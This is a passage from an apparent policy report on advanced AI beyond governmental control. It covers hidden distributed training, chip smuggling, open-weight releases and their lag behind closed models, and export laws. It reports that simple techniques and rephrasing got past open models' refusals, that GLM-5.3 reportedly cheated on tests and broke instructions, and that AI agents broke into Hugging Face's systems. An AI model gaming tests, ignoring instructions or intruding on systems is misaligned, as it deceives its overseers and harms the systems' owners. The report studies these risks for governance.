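where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates T is about four and a half months. It reaches 740 days only because he assumes that the treaty has slowed everyone down. A developer hiding from today's laws would have less than a fifth of that time and would need more than five times as many machines to do the same work. Rahman maintains that even six months would be enough to pass the relevant thresholds. With fewer days, though, the developer has to buy more chips, and the chips are what give a hidden run away.

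The simulation is better supported for the smallest targets in the table than for the largest. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, had 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the smallest target and a two-hundredth of the largest. It went somewhat better than the simulator predicted. But the main formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest scenarios have thousands of sites. Rahman estimates that more pessimistic assumptions about compressing data between sites could cut the quality figure by 49 per cent at 2,000 sites. He also assumes the developer has fresh training text totalling tens of trillions of words and word fragments, more than anyone has so far assembled from the open web.

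### Finding a scattered run

A run at the top of Rahman's table would use about 75,000 H100s and roughly 100 megawatts, as much power as a large data centre. Dividing it into 4,706 sites hides the power draw, but somebody then has to install and repair machines at every site. Rahman rates the possible countermeasures as follows.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
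|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

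Rahman recommends the first four. Whistleblowing could begin at once because it needs no new hardware, and it works better when a run has more sites, since any installer might report it. The memory rule would close a gap in the treaty proposal, which measures clusters only by speed. Rahman estimates that the rule would force the developer to run about five times as many sites for the same quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by roughly half. Inspections have a precedent in the right that the United States and Russia each had between 2011 and 2022 to examine the other's nuclear facilities, and he counts 18 inspections a year. Tax and money-laundering investigators also have long experience with people who split large transactions into small ones.

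The register would probably help regulators most, but part of it doesn't exist yet. To check where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. But Rahman points out that many chips already in use lack the firmware to answer the challenge, and that new training methods can combine old chips with new ones. This gap in the register will last as long as the old chips are worth running.

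Ansari's taxonomy sorts twenty hardware measures by how ready they are. Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls are available today. Software location checks and a chip register could follow fairly soon. Built-in off-switches and counters inside chips that limit how much training they can do still need research, and nobody has a prototype of a system that would require several governments to approve a training run before it could start. The measures that are ready mostly provide information or depend on a company's cooperation, while those a treaty would need against a determined cheat are the least developed.

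Secret training is hardest to detect when a state is behind it. Ansari expects commercial developers to look for software flaws, whereas a government could compromise chips at the factory. A whistleblower scheme in one country also does little to help an engineer inside another country's secret programme. Rahman accepts that no single one of his measures would defeat a determined state, but he thinks that together they would make a hidden run detectable again. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the ability to detect frontier training by its physical signs could erode within a decade, a concession to Mueller's argument that AI is just distributed computing.

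### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

Better algorithms also make the hidden developer's job easier, even if distributed training never improves.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. It will reach 10²⁴ after

t = log(100) / log(g) years.

In Rahman's simulation, that is the difference between 4,706 sites costing $3.8 billion and two sites costing $1.6 million. How long it takes depends on which estimate of g is used.

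| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 2.23 times | 5.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 16 times | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, which covered only the pre-training (the long first stage of training) of language models from 2012 to 2023. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, C. It relates C to training computation, F, by C = k log F + b. Each year, better algorithms raise b by Δb, so the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about six.

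The timeline depends almost entirely on k, the yearly factor of progress, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The capability reaches 10²⁴ in 1.2 years if k is 50 and never if k is 1.

The two highest rates are from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures how quickly the least computation used to reach each level of capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels is 16 times a year, and an average with subjective weights is 60. These rates measure how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, which is what matters for a threshold. The post's forecast for the following year was lower than 60, at about 20 times, with an 80 per cent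 interval from 2 to 200.

An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It describes this figure as a guess that could easily change, and gives two reasons to distrust all such estimates. Much of the gain may come from better data, including distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the estimates usually leave out the computation that went into the larger model. A secret developer can benefit from distillation only with access to a larger model, although somebody else may already have released one.

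The other reason is that the gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to a few changes in how developers build and train models, which help large models far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement over a decade might be only 20-fold, compared with a factor of thousands for large models. Epoch AI converts the paper's results to about 2.23 times a year at 10²³ operations, the lowest rate in the table. If this is right, a threshold becomes outdated more slowly for the small runs that are easiest to hide. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, so applying their results to a frontier model is a large extrapolation.

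Two to four years seems a reasonable central guess, though one year or six would not be very surprising. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to match, but the threshold would then cover more and more ordinary work. Ansari cites research suggesting that a threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

### Chips outside the official count

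A hidden training run also needs chips that no register would link to it. The best-studied source is chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

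Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways. It first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports describe as leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by what each probably sold, which gave a median of about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the first method depends on a guess that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range starting at 10,000.

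Two cases account for most of the known total. In the first, federal prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of organising a $2.5 billion scheme (Fortune, 2026). The second concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

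The 75,000 H100s in Rahman's largest scenario are about a ninth of Epoch AI's central estimate, so enough smuggled chips probably exist for such a run. It is less clear whether one developer could collect them. Many buyers seem to be small, and one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The chips are also hidden mainly from the US government. Reselling them is legal in China, and the Chinese government may know where many of them are.

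None of this shows that anyone has trained a frontier model in secret. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes it unattractive at present, and most developers can still train openly, so they have little to gain from hiding. Searching for known cases can't rule out secret training, because a run that stayed hidden would not be among them. The scale of a run is a better guide to whether it could stay hidden. A 10²⁴ run on two small sites could plausibly go unnoticed, whereas a 10²⁶ run would need thousands of sites, billions of dollars and a large workforce that kept quiet for two years.

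## What happens after model weights are released

Publishing a model's weights is a much easier way to put it beyond control than training it in secret, and several companies do it openly. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Models like this are the clearest cases so far of advanced systems that nobody can recall, and they are much easier to study than a hidden training run.

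### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through servers the developer controls. The developer can check who is asking, run a classifier (a program that looks for dangerous content) over the request and the answer, keep a log, and ban a customer who keeps trying to write malware.

The safeguards a developer runs on its own servers don't work on a downloaded copy, because requests to that copy never reach the developer. The developer has no log of what the copy does and no account to ban, and a classifier runs only if the new operator installs one. The developer also can no longer correct a flaw for every user at once or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes these options as permanently lost.

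A developer may know little about such use. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI never sent Z.ai a request, so the company could not refuse one or see what CAISI was testing. A criminal group with enough hardware could use the model just as privately.

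Other people still have some power over a released model, or at least over those who use it.

| Who | What they can still do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The website hosting the file | Delete it | Copies already downloaded, and other websites |
| A cloud company | Close the account of a customer who runs the model | Customers who move to another cloud or own their machines |
| A chip seller | Refuse new sales | Chips already sold |
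| The developer, as owner of the licence | Sue someone who breaks its terms | Users it cannot identify or bring to court |
| Police and courts | Punish fraud, break-ins and other crimes | Offenders abroad, and harm already done |

Licences are probably the weakest of these. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. Some developers impose few restrictions in the first place. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

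Cloud companies have more power as long as the best open models need expensive machines. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which few people have at home. Many users instead rent access from a hosting company, which could log and block requests much as a closed developer does. But some hosts promise to retain no data, and *How far behind are open models* points out that researchers may choose them to keep their test questions private. Someone planning a crime could also choose them for privacy. The need for expensive machines also declines over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trail the best models by a year or less.

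### How far open models trail closed ones

Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period in which defenders can prepare. If attackers can download a model instead of training one, that period lasts only as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

Most estimates use roughly the same method. The evaluator scores an open model, finds when a closed model first reached that score, and counts the time between them. The estimates differ mainly in how the models are scored.

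Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that covers only hacking skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from an index by the company Artificial Analysis. It measures the time between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored as well as the open-weight model and the day the weights became public.

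AISI tests only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert difficulty, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

CAISI covers hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gives the five equal weight. Its statistics come from school exams, where the same set of results can show both how able the students are and how hard the questions were. The probability that model i solves task j is

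p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On the scale that CAISI publishes, 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds differed by a factor of about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

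| Evaluator and date | Open model | Tests | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best of the day | General | 3 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months, from release dates |
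| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months, from release dates |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of subject. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5, both too close to the maximum for the test to show much difference. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored about 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80. An average weighted towards mathematics will therefore make the two models look closer than one weighted towards software. Open models also seem to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on the short hacking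 tasks and nearly seven on the simulated networks, although it had fewer networks to test with and treats that result as weaker.

Public tests tend to overstate how well open models perform. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind, but DeepSeek chose the tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more generally and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that an open model can score too low if a hosting company runs it badly. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

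The measured lag also depends on when the evaluator stops counting. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. If no better open model appeared for 120 days, the lag would rise to 184 days and average 124, or about four months. The same model could therefore have a two-month lag at release and a four-month average lag. Both figures would understate the distance to models that companies have built but not released, as Raschka acknowledges.

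The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval contains the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the same week as K2.6, so taken alone it is consistent with a lag of zero to about eight months. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because an error in the index is likely to move several models' scores together.

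A reasonable estimate of the gap in mid-2026 was four to eight months, with the low end for short tasks and public tests. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line on one popular index and found that the gap would vanish on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe this result, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

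Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the gap will widen to as much as nine months, though it doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Its reasons are plausible. Most leading open models are Chinese, the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and American developers are getting better at preventing distillation from their models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported a narrowing gap when K3.1 Pro came out, but it based this partly on the model beating OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single test of financial research, which is limited evidence.

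### When a new ability reaches open models

The average lag between closed and open models is less useful for planning if abilities improve in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw two of the largest jumps in its records, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that it could not use its measured lag to predict whether open models would repeat them.

In July, Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and K3 on none. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2,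 but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The assessment concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Z.ai announced it in August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete working exploits without human help. They said Mythos Preview had been the first to show this ability, five months earlier. The security company Irregular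 also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks, although *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it broke its instructions in other tests.

Anthropic had used the interval to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes, and a fix can itself help an attacker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

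### How well the safeguards hold

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard stays in the weights, so a downloaded copy will still refuse some of them. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, but asking again a few times was enough to overcome the refusal.

GLM-5.2 did better in some of CAISI's tests. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Both kinds of request involve much the same skill, so an attacker may only need to describe the work differently.

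Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but it also reflects a real difference between the products, since Anthropic supervises its models as a service, while GLM-5.3's developer does not supervise the released file.

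All these tests left the model's weights unchanged. Someone who holds the weights can also alter the model so that it stops refusing, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, well-intentioned fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training and standard tests did not detect the change. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should probably judge the model by what it can do without safeguards.

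### Use and misuse

Open models are popular. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Some of those ten were about 400 times larger than others, so they pose very different levels of risk. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's earlier models, CAISI said the company was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

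Downloads don't show how much a model is used, though, since one copy may serve a million customers or sit untouched on a disk. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different, because these models can do many of the programming tasks that companies now pay Anthropic for.

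Price helps explain the interest. At the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far, but an attacker may accept that because about seventy attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus.

There is much less public evidence of misuse than of capability. The alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models breached a licence, but whether it was also harmful depends on who is judging. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks were an experiment. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against treating this as proof of safety.

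They are right to separate catastrophe from fraud and routine break-ins. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, so its absence is fairly good evidence that the models available by then had not caused one. A lack of reported cases is poor evidence about fraud or routine break-ins, because the victim often cannot tell which tools the attacker used. A closed developer can find misuse in its own logs and publish it, but the developer of an open model has no logs for the copies other people run. Reported cases would therefore come mostly from closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally.

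Better reporting would not settle what the release changed. Someone who writes malware with GLM-5.3 might otherwise have tricked a closed model into helping, used an older program, or given up. The harm caused by the release is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Benefits are hard to estimate for the same reason, since an attack that fails because somebody fixed a flaw in time usually leaves no trace.

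### The case for releasing weights

Users can rely on continued access to a model whose weights have been released because nobody can withdraw it. AISI, which is more concerned about misuse than most, calls open models a dependable base because providers cannot change or discontinue them. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 would not stop a hospital or ministry from running a model it had already downloaded. Such users can also keep confidential data on their own machines and adapt the model to their needs.

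Open weights also make a model easier to examine. CAISI could test DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro without DeepSeek's permission, and its results were much less favorable. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights themselves.

The economic benefits of releasing weights are harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy and that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. Both figures are for older and broader kinds of sharing, and the researchers admit that there is little direct evidence for open-weight AI. The programming site GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a growing number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

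Those contributors matter to anyone who, like Mueller, fears that control of AI will concentrate power. If every advanced model stayed closed, a few companies and their governments would decide who could use one. Open release lets many more people make that decision. It does less to spread the ability to build such models, because building them still takes a lot of money and computing power. Users who want the best open model still depend on a handful of developers for the next one.

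The sharpest disagreement is about how much open weights help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 will help defenders as well as attackers. How much it helps defenders depends partly on which models they could already use. The organisations that Anthropic chose for early access to Mythos Preview had months to prepare. For everyone else, GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of that kind they could use, and attackers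 could download it on the same day.

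## Which systems laws and state powers reach

Some advanced AI systems are outside effective governance because lawmakers decided to leave them alone, a decision they can reverse, though sometimes with difficulty. Others are outside it because no authority can stop them. For example, a law cannot retrieve a model file from thousands of private disks.

### What the rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, probably covers more kinds of AI than any other binding law. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow, so the Act still applies when a police force uses a military system for ordinary investigations.

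The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, has similar gaps. Article 3(4) excludes national defence. Article 3(2) lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. Article 3(3) excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

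There is a less obvious gap for models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, a model used purely internally does not count as being on the market if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company could probably use its strongest model for its own research for months before those duties applied.

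California's SB 53, passed in 2025, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have identified from using their models internally. The summaries give officials information but no power to halt a model, and the maximum penalty under the law is $1 million per violation. The reporting duty covers only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also reserves its main duties for large developers.

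SB 53's compute threshold leaves out more than its revenue test does. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had crossed 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵. On those figures, SB 53 does not cover Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes judged able to attack small company networks, whatever Moonshot's revenue. The EU's AI Act would reach further, because Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

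The AI Act also covers some models that nobody can shut down. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission real control over hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its own files and pay the fine, but could not recall anyone else's copies.

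| System | Why the authority lacks control | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| A European army's own AI system | Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts it | A national law, or new EU treaties |
| A model that a company uses only internally | Most EU duties begin when a model reaches the market | An amendment |
| A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, under California law | It falls below the threshold | A lower threshold |
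| Another country's military model | The authority has no jurisdiction | That country's agreement |
| An open-weight model that people have downloaded | Nobody can recall the copies | No change in the law |

Lawmakers chose to exempt the first three, but some of these exemptions would be harder to repeal than others. California could lower its threshold with an ordinary bill. The European Parliament could not simply delete the military exemption, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and changing the treaty requires the consent of all of them. A single country could still pass rules for its own army, and it could easily find the operator.

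### How the United States switched off two models

The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best evidence so far of how quickly a state can stop a closed model. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, the order followed an executive order of 2 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

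Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute, with fair rules and technical evidence.

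This account comes from Anthropic, which had a large financial stake in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's latest valuation was above $900 billion and that it had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and officials said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. The Commerce Department revoked the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

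Users could reach both models only through hosted servers, so Anthropic could cut everyone off without having to find any of them. Officials needed to compel only one company, which had offices, executives and a planned share sale within American jurisdiction. The legal basis also suited a hosted service. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

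Officials may not always need an order to restrict a model. According to the broadcaster DW, OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that depends on the government for contracts and permits has good reasons to agree to such a request. But an informal arrangement gives outsiders even less to check than the letter to Anthropic did.

None of this would have worked nearly as well against Kimi K3. The US government could order American cloud companies to stop hosting a Chinese model, which would affect some users. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the US government can't switch off Moonshot's own servers in China or recall downloaded copies.

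### China's proposed controls on models leaving the country

China's government can give orders to Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in October 2026 it proposed new controls on exports of their technology. Announcement 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide for exporters by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

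According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, one ban would cover AI that writes malicious code, disguises it to avoid detection, and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Others would cover models trained on what China classes as "core data" and AI agents for highly sensitive settings.

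The licensing rule matters more for general-purpose models. It would apply to a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any of three tests.

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, more than any released Chinese model had used.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models of that size, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, use, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

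The parameter test is more likely than the compute test to cover Chinese developers' models. These developers are short of chips, so they often build very large models in which only a small part is active for any given task. Such models can be capable without much training computation. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could deliberately stay under 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test might still cover the model, since ranking organisations often disagree and a high place on one narrow list could be enough.

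How a restricted model reaches foreign users would matter as much as its size.

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Users run a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
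| The developer installs it on other infrastructure abroad | Counts as an export and needs a licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

Publishing weights is the least reversible of these routes, yet it would be regulated more lightly than installing a copy for one foreign customer. A rule meant only to keep dangerous models under control would probably restrict publication more. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the Commerce Ministry also wants to support open-source development, and that exports with an automatic licence could proceed as soon as the company registers them. ChinaTalk groups the entry on frontier models with those that mainly protect intellectual property. If that is right, Beijing worries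 about losing a technical lead at least as much as about what a downloaded model might do.

Even with automatic licences, the government would know about a release beforehand and could stop granting licences. A model that is already public stays outside the controls permanently, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Automatic licences also cover only restricted technologies, not banned ones, so a company could not use one to publish a tool built for attacking government networks.

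So far, only a registration system is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or let a foreign owner take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The rule also covers exports that were already under way on that date. In this report's terms, registration is monitoring, and the proposed licences would add control. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced registration alongside a draft, and thinks officials are collecting data before they decide which technologies should need a licence.

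The rule on foreign ownership reflects a recent dispute. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, and a Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal. Under the catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved its headquarters out of China.

So far, registration does not seem to have stopped open releases. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported the claim in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, and two companies are a small sample.

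The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in a post of 3 December titled *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still describes the catalogue changes as a proposal. The tests and exemptions could therefore change, and businesses abroad that build on Chinese models cannot yet tell which future releases they will be able to download. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes this uncertainty for Indian companies, which can keep the copies they already have but depend on the Chinese government for access to the next model.

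### How Chinese developers changed their releases

Several Chinese companies limited what they released in the weeks after the draft appeared. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

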